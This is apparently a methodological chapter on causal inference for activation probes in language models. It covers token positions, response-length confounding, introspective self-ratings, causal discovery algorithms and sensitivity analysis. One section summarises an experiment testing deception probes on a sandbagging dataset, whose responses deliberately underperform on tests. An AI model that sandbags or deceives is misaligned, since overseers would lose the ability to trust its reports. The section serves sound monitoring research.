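A probe can predict a behaviour, rather than only detect it, if its readings come before the behaviour. The shop's team took its readings at the end of each prompt, before the assistant had written anything. If the team had averaged over the response instead, the readings would have included the activations at any competitor's name, and a high reading might only have meant that the assistant had already written the name.

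### Which words a reading covers

Suppose a probe scores 8 on each token of a competitor's name and 0 on every other token. A 100-token response containing a five-token name has an average reading of 0.4, and a response without one has an average of 0. The average reading therefore separates the two kinds of response with an AUROC of 1, but the reading just before the name appears is 0 in every run, so it can't be used to predict the name.

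Averaging also makes the reading depend on response length. The same name gives an average of 0.8 in a 50-token response and 0.08 in a 500-token response, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 would miss violations in long responses.

| Position of the reading | What the activations can reflect | What a high AUROC can support |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The prompt | Prediction before any output |
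| A fixed early token of the response | The prompt and the opening words | Prediction, if the behaviour has not begun |
| Average over the response | The prompt and the behaviour's own words | Detection |
| After a follow-up question | All of these and the question | Detection, possibly altered by the question |

To predict the behaviour partway through a response, a researcher must use only readings taken before it begins. Responses without the behaviour have no such cutoff, and choosing one poorly can create a false association. Suppose readings start at 0 and rise by 0.01 per token in every response, rule violations begin at token 40, and responses without a violation end at token 120. Taking one reading just before each violation and one at the end of every other response gives about 0.4 and 1.2, so low readings seem to predict violations. The researcher should instead compare all responses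 at the same token, excluding those in which a violation has already begun.

### Predicting a response from the prompt alone

Readings at the last prompt token can predict features that appear much later in a response. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) fitted linear probes to Llama 3.1 8B at that token, in layer 18 of 32. On 27 text-classification datasets, the model wrote an explanation and then an answer, and they used the probes to predict the answer before the explanation began.

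They used held-out data to find a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were right. When the probe's confidence passed the threshold, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation. Otherwise the model responded as usual. This reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Other probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They made confident predictions on about 15% of prompts in one dataset, 44% in another and 83% in a third, and over 90% of these predictions were right. Predicting whether a response would follow a required JSON format was harder, and the probes made no confident predictions on one of three datasets.

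A probe could predict a model's answers well without detecting the model's plans. If a model answers 88% of questions correctly, a probe that only recognised correct answers would match the model's answers 88% of the time. Ashok and May found that the model was more often wrong where the probe mispredicted its answer. Such a probe would produce this pattern, although hard questions could also cause both errors. Testing the probe only on questions that the model gets wrong would help, because the correct answer then differs from the model's. Similarly, the dataset with 83% coverage mixes malicious and benign requests, so the probe may only have recognised malice. Comparing malicious requests that the model refused with those it answered would test this.

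To check for an effect of length, Ashok and May correlated the probe's success with the number of tokens and found little correlation for either the prompt (−0.004) or the response (−0.06). The probe was therefore about equally reliable on short and long prompts, but its predictions could still have depended on length or vocabulary. A text-only baseline would test this more directly.

Probes were also tested at earlier token positions. On one dataset, CosmoQA, they were near chance in the first quarter of the question and improved sharply at the final tokens. Part of this difference was inevitable, because the early tokens come before the answer options and so can't contain information about them.

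Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, predicted a wider range of properties from eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, and the targets were:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option it would choose after giving a reason
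- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual claim correctly.

The probes did better than guessing on all six. They were less accurate but still beat the baseline when the researchers trained them on one dataset and tested them on another (for example, two collections of mathematics problems). Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that models plan their responses and that the probes found general patterns rather than quirks of one dataset.

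A probe that also works on a second dataset may still rely on surface features that both datasets share. For example, longer mathematics problems probably need more steps in both. Predicting a response's length also doesn't require access to the plan of the model generating it, since *Scout Before You Route* predicted other models' output lengths from a small model's activations.

Dong and colleagues then took the probes they had fitted at the end of the prompt and applied them at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the beginning, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overall plan, concentrates on individual words and then returns to the plan. Alternatively, the same information might have been present in the middle along a different direction, which these probes would miss. Fitting a new probe at each position would distinguish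 these explanations.

### The same responses averaged in two ways

The choice of tokens can even reverse the effect of a change in the text. This evidence comes from an informal experiment described in a forum post, without peer review. The author trained deception probes on 287 role-playing examples and tested them on 912 responses from a sandbagging dataset, which includes responses that deliberately underperform on a test. The main test used a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. It processed existing responses instead of writing them, so the readings can't reflect its own decision to deceive.

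One probe averaged activations over the whole response and another over the last four tokens. The author also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated the same answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The author had chosen the four-token window using another Llama model and fixed the analysis before running this test, so selective reporting is less likely to explain the difference.

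The experiment can't identify the cause, because each way of averaging had its own fitted probe. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had led to a response being labelled "deceptive", so the label no longer described the text. Knowing only which benchmark a question came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. The pattern also appeared within each benchmark, but one had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones. The main test used one small model, so the result is mainly a reason for researchers to report which tokens they averaged and to check whether another choice changes their conclusion.

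### Eight models rate their own states

A question can also come between a reading and the behaviour. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) and its revised version, *Don't Ask*, studied whether a model's rating of its own emotional state agrees with a probe reading.

The revised study covers eight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, one on each of 100 topics. At every turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added a question asking for a rating from 0 to 9. The ratings covered four affective concepts: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each digit.

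The probes came from responses written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. The researchers compared their readings at four positions:

- Start: the token where the assistant's latest response begins.
- Prior: the average over that response.
- Next: the token where the assistant's following response begins, after an ordinary message from the user.
- Post: the token where the assistant's answer to the rating question begins.

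Next and Post belong to two continuations of the same conversation, one where the user continues the topic and one where the user asks for a rating.

Turns in the same conversation resemble each other, as do conversations on the same topic. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes both overall relationships and offsets for groups of observations. For each concept, its main terms were:

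rating = a + b × reading + c × log(turn) + topic offset + conversation offset + d × log(turn) + error.

- a is the baseline rating for each language model.
- b is the association between reading and rating, which can differ between language models.
- c is each language model's average change in rating over a conversation.
- The topic offset applies to all eight conversations on a topic.
- The conversation offset applies to all ten turns of one conversation.
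- d is the difference between that conversation's change over turns and the average change.

The regression estimates the first three freely, as fixed effects. It treats the two offsets and d as random effects drawn from normal distributions centred on zero, which pulls noisy estimates towards zero. For example, suppose conversation offsets have a variance of 1 and individual ratings have an error variance of 4. If the ten ratings in one conversation average 2 points above expectation, the estimated offset is 2 × 1 / (1 + 4/10), or about 1.4.

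Because of this shrinkage, b can still partly reflect differences between conversations. To isolate the association within conversations, a researcher can subtract each conversation's average reading from its individual readings before fitting the model.

The next table gives b, the number of standard deviations the rating changes for each standard deviation of change in the reading, averaged over the eight language models.

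| Concept | Start | Prior | Next | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The association was between 0.02 and 0.11 for readings averaged over the response before the question (Prior), and between 0.09 and 0.33 for readings at a single token after it (Post). Averaging doesn't explain the difference, because Start readings also come from a single token and their results resemble those at Prior.

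After the question, the reading also explained more of the variation in ratings within conversations. Among combinations of model and concept with a significant positive association, it explained an average of 2.0% at Prior (13 combinations) and 13.6% at Post (19 combinations). Both averages are exaggerated because they include only significant combinations. Over all 32 combinations, the reading explained 1.0% at Prior and 8.4% at Post.

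The stronger association at Post is expected, because the later layers compute the rating partly from the activations the probe scores there. A probe could succeed at Post by detecting the number the model is about to give. Prior is a better test of whether the rating reflects a state that existed during the conversation, and the evidence there is weak. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last response raised the association at Prior by at most 0.05.

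The question itself also shifted the readings. Martorell and Bianchi measured this displacement as

(average reading at Post − average reading at Next) / standard deviation at Next.

Its median size was 3.1 standard deviations, and readings varied much less at Post than at Next. Start readings correlated with Next readings at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the concept, while Post readings correlated with them at only 0.00 to 0.17. A reading taken after the question therefore poorly predicts what the reading would have been without the question.

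Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking for a rating changes the state that the probe measures. But the model is about to write a single digit at Post and several sentences at Next. The probes were fitted on prose, so part of the displacement may come from the format of the answer. A question that asks about feelings but allows a free-text reply would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of being asked.

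### Other questions, other probes and steering

Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate the length or formality of their last response. These questions shifted the affective readings about as much as questions about feelings did. For interest, the average displacement was −5.2 standard deviations after the length question and −5.3 after the question about interest. The shift therefore can't depend mainly on being asked about an emotion. (All the questions asked for a single digit, so the format explanation remains open.)

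These questions also served as a negative control for the association at Post. Happiness ratings had an association of 0.33 with the wellbeing reading taken after the happiness question, but only 0.07 with the reading taken after the length question. If any rating question could produce the association, the two values would be equal. The happiness rating therefore depends on activations that arise while the model answers the happiness question.

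Comparing each rating with the readings for other concepts tests specificity. If a happiness rating reflects wellbeing, it should be more strongly associated with the wellbeing probe than with the other three. The matching probe had the strongest association in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and shuffling the probes' names at random would give about 8. In LLaMA 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing reading and 0.03 with the focus reading. A more sensitive comparison, based on the size of the associations, favoured the matching probe slightly more than chance.

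The models also rated how the user and the assistant seemed. A model's rating of its own focus was more closely associated with its rating of the user's focus (0.38) than with its rating of the assistant's (0.31). For the other three concepts, self-ratings were more closely associated with ratings of the assistant. Self-ratings may therefore partly reflect the mood of the whole conversation.

Steering tests whether the activations influence the rating. Martorell and Bianchi added each probe's direction to the activations in one set of runs and subtracted it in another. When they did this throughout the conversation, in both the question and the answer, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The average difference between the two sets of runs was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about 1 point for each of the other concepts.

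Random directions can change ratings too. In LLaMA 3B, the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 random directions for interest, focus and impulsivity, but for wellbeing, seven random directions had a larger effect than the probe's. In LLaMA 1B, only the wellbeing direction had a larger effect than all the random ones.

For LLaMA 3B, the researchers also steered only part of the text. The table shows the resulting difference in rating points.

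| Concept | Throughout | Before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Most of the effect came from steering activations during the question and answer. Steering only the previous response changed the rating by at most 0.05 points, even though it moved the readings on that response by 9 to 16 times their usual standard deviation. Because the words of the conversation stayed the same, this test shows that the altered activations in the response had little influence on the rating through attention. It doesn't show what would have happened if they had also changed the words. A study that tested only steering throughout the response, question and answer would have found a clear causal effect and might have attributed it to the state before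 the question.

### Drift over a conversation

The mixed-effects model includes the turn number because readings and ratings both drift as a conversation gets longer, which creates a false correlation between them. If turn number accounts for half the variance in readings and a quarter of the variance in ratings, and both rise along the same curve, their correlation is √(0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.35, even if they are unrelated within every turn. If one rises and the other falls, the correlation is about −0.35.

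In the self-report study, the average rating rose between turns 1 and 10 for all four concepts, by 0.30 to 0.86 points. The readings at Prior fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations for wellbeing, interest and focus, and rose by 0.64 for impulsivity. This drift therefore lowered the correlation between ratings and readings for most concepts. Adding turn terms increased the number of significantly positive associations from 7 to 13 out of 32, and reduced the number of significantly negative ones from 11 to 2. The association for wellbeing changed from significantly negative to significantly positive in both LLaMA 8B and Gemma 4B.

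As with prompt length, a single term for turn number can fail to remove all the confounding. If the readings and the behaviour both jump after the first turn and then stay level, a straight line over ten turns explains 27% of the variance from the jump and a logarithmic curve explains 52%. A separate indicator for each turn explains all of it. Martorell and Bianchi found that a logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, but the readings changed most between the first two turns, so some drift may have remained.

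Comparing conversations at the same turn avoids this problem. Martorell and Bianchi also did this, and the average correlation at Prior was between 0.08 and 0.13, with no clear change over the conversation. However, these comparisons don't control for topic, which could affect both the reading and the rating.

Adjusting for turn also discards some legitimate evidence. If a model became less interested during a conversation and gave lower ratings as a result, the shared decline would support the claim that its ratings track its state. Here the ratings and readings drifted in opposite directions for three of the four concepts, so drift offered little support for that claim.

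The first version of the study reached a much more favourable conclusion. It used 40 conversations with LLaMA 3B and reported rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the ratings and readings of the previous response. In the revised study, the turn-adjusted associations for the same model are between 0.01 and 0.06, and none differs significantly from zero.

Drift can't account for all of this change, because the first version also found correlations of 0.26 to 0.65 within the first turn. The researchers had also changed the set of conversations, the regression and how they calculated the probe directions. This model's average interest reading rose over a conversation in the first version but fell in the revised one, which suggests that the new probes measure something different. Running the old and new probes on the same conversations would show how much of the change came from the new probes.

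### Controlling for earlier turns

In an ordinary conversation, each response becomes part of the next prompt, so earlier behaviour may be a confounder. A causal graph over two turns of the shop's conversations might have these arrows:

- Topic → both readings and both behaviours.
- First reading → first behaviour, second reading and second behaviour. The later tokens can draw on earlier activations through attention.
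- First behaviour → second reading and second behaviour.
- Second reading → second behaviour.

Whether a control is appropriate depends on which reading's effect the researcher wants to estimate.

| Control | For the effect of the second reading on the second behaviour | For the total effect of the first reading on the second behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Removes confounding | Removes confounding |
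| First reading | Removes confounding | Not a control |
| First behaviour | Removes confounding | Blocks a real effect |
| Second reading | Not a control | Blocks a real effect |

For example, suppose every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and only three effects are non-zero. Increasing the first reading by 1 raises the first behaviour by 0.5. Increasing the first behaviour by 1 raises the second reading by 0.6 and the second behaviour by 0.4. The second reading then has a correlation of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with the second behaviour, despite having no effect on it. The first reading has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 with the second behaviour, all of it due to a real effect. Controlling for the first behaviour reduces both associations to zero, which correctly removes the second reading's spurious association but also hides the first reading's real effect.

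Researchers who control for earlier behaviour should usually control for the earlier reading as well. A user's irritation, for example, might make a violation more likely in both turns. The first behaviour is then a collider, and controlling for it opens the path second reading ← first reading → first behaviour ← irritation → second behaviour. Controlling for the first reading too closes this path. If irritation also affects the second reading directly, it remains a confounder, and the researcher has to measure it.

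With more turns, a regression can include the previous reading and the previous behaviour at every turn:

behaviour(t) = a + b × reading(t) + c × behaviour(t − 1) + d × reading(t − 1) + turn indicators + error.

Researchers often also subtract each conversation's average from its data to remove stable differences between conversations. In short conversations, this biases c because the average includes the later outcomes that the regression is trying to predict. With nine usable turns and no effect of the readings, a true c of 0.4 would be estimated at about 0.24. The regression then under-adjusts for earlier behaviour, and b can include some of the effect that was not adjusted for.

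The self-report study asked every question in a separate copy of the conversation, so a model never saw its earlier ratings and they couldn't influence later ones. The shop's team can't measure violations this way, because they occur in the conversation itself. It can instead write two versions of the first response, identical except that one names a competitor, and sample 20 continuations of each. Because the team decides which version the model sees, any reliable difference in later violations must come from the name and not from whatever made the model use it.

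## When the causal order is unknown

In that experiment, the team sets the order of events. With existing data, researchers may not know whether a covariate came before or after the reading, and the right controls depend on which came first. They can work out part of the order from the model's architecture.

### What the architecture fixes

*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes information in a left-to-right model as moving between tokens both upward and downward through the layers. Attention carries it upward by letting a later token draw on the activations of earlier ones. Information moves downward only through the text, when the model generates the next token from the top layer's output and takes it in at the bottom layer.

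A reading at layer 18 of token 50 therefore can't depend on any later token, or on any higher layer at token 50. It can depend on higher layers at earlier tokens, but only through the words the model wrote.

Response length and a judge's verdict can't affect a reading taken at the last prompt token, because both come after it. Researchers can therefore discard every causal graph with an arrow from either one to that reading. If the reading still correlates with response length, either the activations influence the length or some feature of the prompt affects both the reading and the length.

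The causal order is different in some architectures. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) introduces a model whose lowest layer can draw directly on the highest layer at earlier tokens. In diffusion language models, a word near the end of a passage can affect activations near the beginning.

### Where the order stays open

Three common kinds of data leave the order unclear:

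- Readings averaged over a response. The average covers tokens before, during and after the behaviour, so each may have influenced the other.
- Labels for whole conversations. If a judge calls a ten-turn conversation deceptive, the deception may have occurred in turn 2 and the reading in turn 5. Asking the judge to mark the first deceptive turn would settle the order.
- Two readings at one token. A reading from a lower layer can reflect something that affects a higher one, but at the same layer the architecture gives no order.

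Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they measure two things at one visit. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, gives the example of exercise and body mass index. Exercise may lower body mass, and a high body mass may make exercise harder, so body mass could be a mediator or a confounder of the effect of exercise on heart disease. If a study has repeated measurements, VanderWeele suggests controlling for body mass at the previous visit, because current exercise can't have changed it.

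The equivalent for two probes is to take the covariate's reading at an earlier token. A user hostility reading taken at the end of the user's message can't mediate the effect of a deception reading taken 20 tokens into the response. But it also doesn't control for any confounding that arises during those 20 tokens.

### Response length as confounder, mediator or collider

Suppose the shop's team finds the same correlations as in the partial correlation example, but with response length instead of prompt length. The reading correlates at 0.40 with the share of responses that break the rule and at 0.70 with average response length, and length correlates at 0.50 with that share. Controlling for length again reduces the reading's correlation with rule-breaking from 0.40 to 0.08.

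The table shows which figure is appropriate under four graphs, assuming no other common causes.

| Causal graph | Role of response length | Figure for the reading's effect | Possible at last prompt token? | Possible for a response average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length → reading and violations; reading → violations | Confounder | 0.08 | No | Yes |
| Reading → length → violations; reading → violations | Mediator | 0.40 in total, 0.08 directly | Yes | Yes |
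| Reading → violations; both → length | Collider | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| Violations → reading; both → length | Collider | Neither (no effect) | No | Yes |

The correlations can't show which graph is right. With every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the confounder graph reproduces all three correlations if length raises the reading by 0.70 and violations by 0.43, and the reading raises violations by 0.10. The 0.10 slope corresponds to the partial correlation of 0.08. The graph in the third row fits equally well if the reading raises violations by 0.40 and length by 0.60, and violations raise length by 0.26.

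Published studies offer some support for each role. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone could produce this difference. If every claim had a 10% chance of being false, a response with 3 claims would have a 27% chance of containing a false one, and a response with 18 claims would have an 85% chance.

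Errors may also make answers longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer, and suggests that a model elaborates on an initial mistake and then makes further ones. The paper also reports that Eigenscore, a hallucination detector based on activations, correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89 in two models, and concludes that such detectors may mainly track length. But if mistakes make answers longer, a detector that responded to mistakes would correlate with length too. Average answer length alone did about as well as Eigenscore, with AUROCs of 0.72 against 0.75 for one model and 0.71 against 0.69 for the other, which is stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion.

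Length can affect the recorded outcome without affecting the true one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, compared eight uncertainty scores against seven automatic methods of marking answers. Several of the scores and the marking methods based on word overlap with a reference answer varied with answer length. Length alone therefore predicted "correctness" competitively under those methods, but ranked last when language models did the marking. Santilli and colleagues also prove that marking errors unrelated to the score pull its AUROC towards 0.5, while errors that share a bias with the score can raise or lower it.

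*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's responses with those of a baseline model, and the judge favours longer ones. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard responses was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression and set the difference in length to zero, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Controlling for a mediator was reasonable here because they wanted the direct effect, which is the preference that would remain if both responses were the same length.

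### Using timing to rule out graphs

With a last-prompt-token reading, only the second and third graphs are possible. Both give a total effect of 0.40, so the team doesn't need to know which is right unless it wants the direct effect. The team still has to control for prompt length, topic and format, because the table assumes that nothing else affects both the reading and violations.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured a model's confidence at the first meaningful token of its answer, using how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. The answer's eventual length can't have affected this score. The score's correlation with length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25 across three models and two sets of trivia questions. Controlling for whether the answer was correct reduced the correlation to between −0.02 and −0.04 on one set, but it was still about −0.18 for two models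 on the other. Because the score came before the rest of the answer, the remaining correlation must come from the question or from the model's state at that token.

Averaging over a response's tokens leaves all four graphs possible. In *LARFT* (2026), for example, probes could recover a response's final length at the first generated token, but only from about layer 10 upwards. *LARFT* interprets this as planning. At the last generated token, the probes could also recover the length from shallow layers, which *LARFT* interprets as counting. The average may therefore contain both a plan that influences length and a count that length determines.

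Total response length also obscures the order of events. If the assistant names a competitor at token 40 and stops at token 120, the last 80 tokens can't have caused the violation and may be a result of it. Whether the response was still going at token 40 can matter, however, which is another reason to compare responses at the same token.

### Reporting a range

If several causal graphs remain plausible, the team can report the estimate under each. For the response average, it might write that the reading's effect is 0.40 if length is a mediator or a result of violations, 0.08 if length is a confounder, and zero if violations raise the reading. Reporting 0.24, the midpoint of 0.08 and 0.40, would be a mistake because none of the graphs gives that estimate.

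Each estimate also needs its own confidence interval. With 400 prompts, the 95% intervals are 0.31 to 0.48 for the raw correlation and −0.02 to 0.18 for the partial correlation, so the results are compatible with anything from no effect to 0.48. Collecting more responses would narrow both intervals but would not bring them closer together. Taking the probe reading at the end of the prompt instead would exclude two of the graphs.

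The range covers only the graphs that the team considered. A hidden confounder could put the true effect outside it.

### Choosing controls with partial knowledge

Even without a full graph, researchers may know whether each covariate affects the reading and whether it affects the outcome. VanderWeele's disjunctive cause criterion requires only this knowledge. It selects every covariate that precedes the reading and affects the reading, the outcome or both. VanderWeele adds two qualifications:

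- Leave out any covariate known to be an instrument, which affects the reading but has no other connection to the outcome.
- Include a proxy for an unmeasured common cause, even if the proxy itself affects neither.

For a last-prompt-token reading, the shop's team might apply the rule as follows.

| Covariate | Affects the reading | Affects violations | Control for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
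| Sampling temperature | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final punctuation mark | Yes | No | No, as an instrument |
| A rater's score for prompt quality | No | No | No, as a possible collider |
| Keyword count that stands in for topic | No | No | Yes, as a proxy |
| Response length | No | Perhaps | No, as it comes later |

Controlling only for common causes can fail when one of them was not recorded. Suppose each department of the shop writes its own system prompt and picks its own sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into the choice of words, but nobody recorded the department. If the wording of the prompt affects only the reading and the temperature affects only the violation rate, the department confounds the reading and the violation rate. Controlling for temperature removes this confounding, although temperature is not a common cause of the two.

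If at least one subset of the measured covariates is enough to remove confounding, the set selected by the disjunctive cause criterion is also enough. Controlling for everything that precedes the reading lacks this guarantee, because it could mean controlling for the quality score, which could create M-bias. But *Confounder Selection* (2022) notes that when no subset is enough, using the criterion can leave more bias than controlling for everything that precedes the reading. This limitation is serious for prompts, because tone, vocabulary and other unmeasured features may always confound the comparison.

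Statistical rules can't replace knowledge of the causal order. Some researchers treat a covariate as a confounder if controlling for it changes the estimate by more than 10%. Controlling for response length changes the shop's estimate by 80% under all four graphs, so length would count as a confounder under this rule whichever graph is correct.

### Equivalent graphs, and the PC and FCI algorithms

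Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data. They face a basic limit, because different graphs can imply exactly the same conditional independencies. Such graphs are Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a graphical test for this. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states it, two graphs are equivalent if and only if they share:

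- the same skeleton, meaning the same pairs of variables with an arrow between them, in either direction
- the same v-structures, meaning colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

For example, the chains reading → length → violations and reading ← length ← violations are equivalent to the fork reading ← length → violations, but not to the collider reading → length ← violations.

If arrows connect all three pairs of variables, there can be no v-structure, so all six possible graphs are equivalent, which is why the graphs in the earlier table fit the same correlations. If we know that the reading came first, only two of the six remain possible.

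The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for the equivalence class in three steps:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others, starting with the empty set.
3. Add arrowheads where the tests imply a v-structure, then any others that follow from those.

On the shop's data, PC's result depends on the sample size. With 400 prompts, the partial correlation of 0.08 is not significant, so PC removes the line between the reading and violations and leaves reading – length – violations, without arrowheads. With 1,000 prompts, the same correlation is significant, so PC keeps all three lines. If the third graph in the table is correct, PC misses an effect of 0.40 with 400 prompts, because controlling for the collider nearly cancels it.

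*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) shows that the PC algorithm's output can be wrong even when it contains no conflicts or ambiguities to signal an error. In one of the paper's examples, PC missed an effect of 0.04 in most simulations, even with 10,000 samples.

PC also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independencies beyond those implied by d-separation in the true graph. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists three ways to violate it: paths that cancel, effects that appear only when two causes combine, and variables that are exact functions of others. An end-of-prompt reading is an exact function of its prompt, as in a case where the shop has four prompts and the true graph is prompt → reading → violations.

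| Prompt | Reading | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | High | 60% |
| B | High | 60% |
| C | Low | 20% |
| D | Low | 20% |

The reading never varies within a prompt, so PC finds it independent of violations given the prompt. Prompts A and B, which have high readings, share one violation rate, and prompts C and D, which have low readings, share another, so PC also finds the prompt independent of violations given the reading. It then removes the lines linking violations to the prompt and to the reading, which leaves violations connected to nothing even though the two rates differ by 40 points. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a general version of this example.

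Researchers could leave the prompt's identity out of the data, but it would then be a hidden common cause, and PC assumes there are none. The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm allows for hidden common causes, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes its output as a partly directed graph. If every test on the shop's three variables found a dependence, the graph would show only that each pair is connected. The graph would not show whether the reading affects violations or a feature of the prompt affects both.

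*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) points out that the earlier methods it reviews for detecting deterministic relations recover only an equivalence class and don't allow for hidden confounders. For probe readings, the known order of tokens and layers is usually more informative than a search with such methods.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

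Sensitivity analysis accepts that a hidden confounder may exist and calculates how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a bound for risk ratios that holds for any kind of confounder. It needs two numbers:

- a, the largest ratio by which any value of the confounder is more common among high readings than among low ones
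- b, the largest ratio by which the confounder changes the rate of the behaviour at a given level of the reading.

The confounder can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

B = a × b / (a + b − 1).

In the example of 1,000 prompts, the behaviour occurs in 52% of prompts with high readings and 28% of those with low readings, a risk ratio of 1.86. A confounder with ratios of 4 and 3 gives B = 12/6 = 2.0, so it could explain the whole association. Prompt length has these ratios in the example, since 80% of prompts with high readings are long, compared with 20% of those with low readings, and the behaviour occurs in 60% of long prompts and 20% of short ones. A team that had not recorded length would therefore have been right to worry that an unmeasured confounder explained the association.

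The E-value is the smallest strength that would be enough if both ratios were equal. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives the formula for a risk ratio RR above 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 1.86, the E-value is about 3.1. The lower limit of the 95% interval is about 1.58, which has an E-value of 2.5, so a weaker confounder could make the result non-significant. A confounder with one ratio below the E-value can still explain the result if its other ratio is high enough, for example if the first is 2.1 and the second is 10.

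For regressions, Cinelli and Hazlett proposed the robustness value, which *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends to exposures shared by whole groups. (An end-of-prompt reading is such an exposure if the group is all the responses to one prompt.) The robustness value is the share of the remaining variance that a confounder would have to explain in both the reading and the outcome to reduce the estimate to zero. If r is the partial correlation between them and f² = r² / (1 − r²), then

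RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

For the shop's raw correlation of 0.40, f² is 0.19 and the robustness value is 35%. For a partial correlation of 0.08, the robustness value is about 8%. In the extreme case where the confounder explains all the remaining variance in the outcome, it would have to explain only r² of the variance in the reading to eliminate the correlation. That is 16% for the raw correlation and less than 1% for the partial one.

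Neither the E-value nor the robustness value shows whether a sufficiently strong confounder exists. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that using them usually requires judging directly how large the bias could plausibly be. Measured covariates can guide that judgement. In *Long Story Short* (2021), a study of petrol demand had robustness values of only 1% to 2%, while a rough measure of income explained about 15% of the remaining variation in price and 7% of that in demand. An unmeasured factor much weaker than income could therefore have changed the conclusion.

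Both measures can make an end-of-prompt reading look more robust than it is, because the prompt text completely determines the reading. If the text itself is the confounder, a is infinite and B equals b. Differences between prompts could then explain the association by changing the violation rate by a factor of 1.86, well below the E-value of 3.1.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an association that should be absent if the analysis has removed confounding. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, explain that a control outcome must share the real outcome's confounders but not be affected by the exposure. Likewise, a control exposure must share the real exposure's confounders but have no effect on the real outcome.

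A second model's behaviour on the same prompts can serve as a control outcome for a probe. The first model's activations can't affect it, but prompt length, topic and format may influence both models. Suppose the reading has a risk ratio of 1.86 for violations by its own model and 1.80 for violations by the other. Features of the prompts could then explain most of the association, though they might not if the same prompts produce similar internal states in both models and those states cause the violations. A ratio near 1 for the second model would be more informative, because it would be evidence against any confounder that affects both models alike.

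Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what counts as a null result. If a team requires the ratio's 95% interval to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the behaviour appears in 40% of runs, it would need about 1,300 high and 1,300 low readings. With 500 of each, even a ratio of exactly 1 would have an interval from 0.86 to 1.16. A null result can also arise because two biases cancel or because the control omits an important confounder.

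Researchers rarely explain why their control shares the right confounders. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical papers in which only 4.3% gave this explanation and 43.5% didn't specify which bias they meant to address. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) write in *Negative controls* that an unexpected association doesn't prove confounding, since measurement error or selection on a collider can also produce one.

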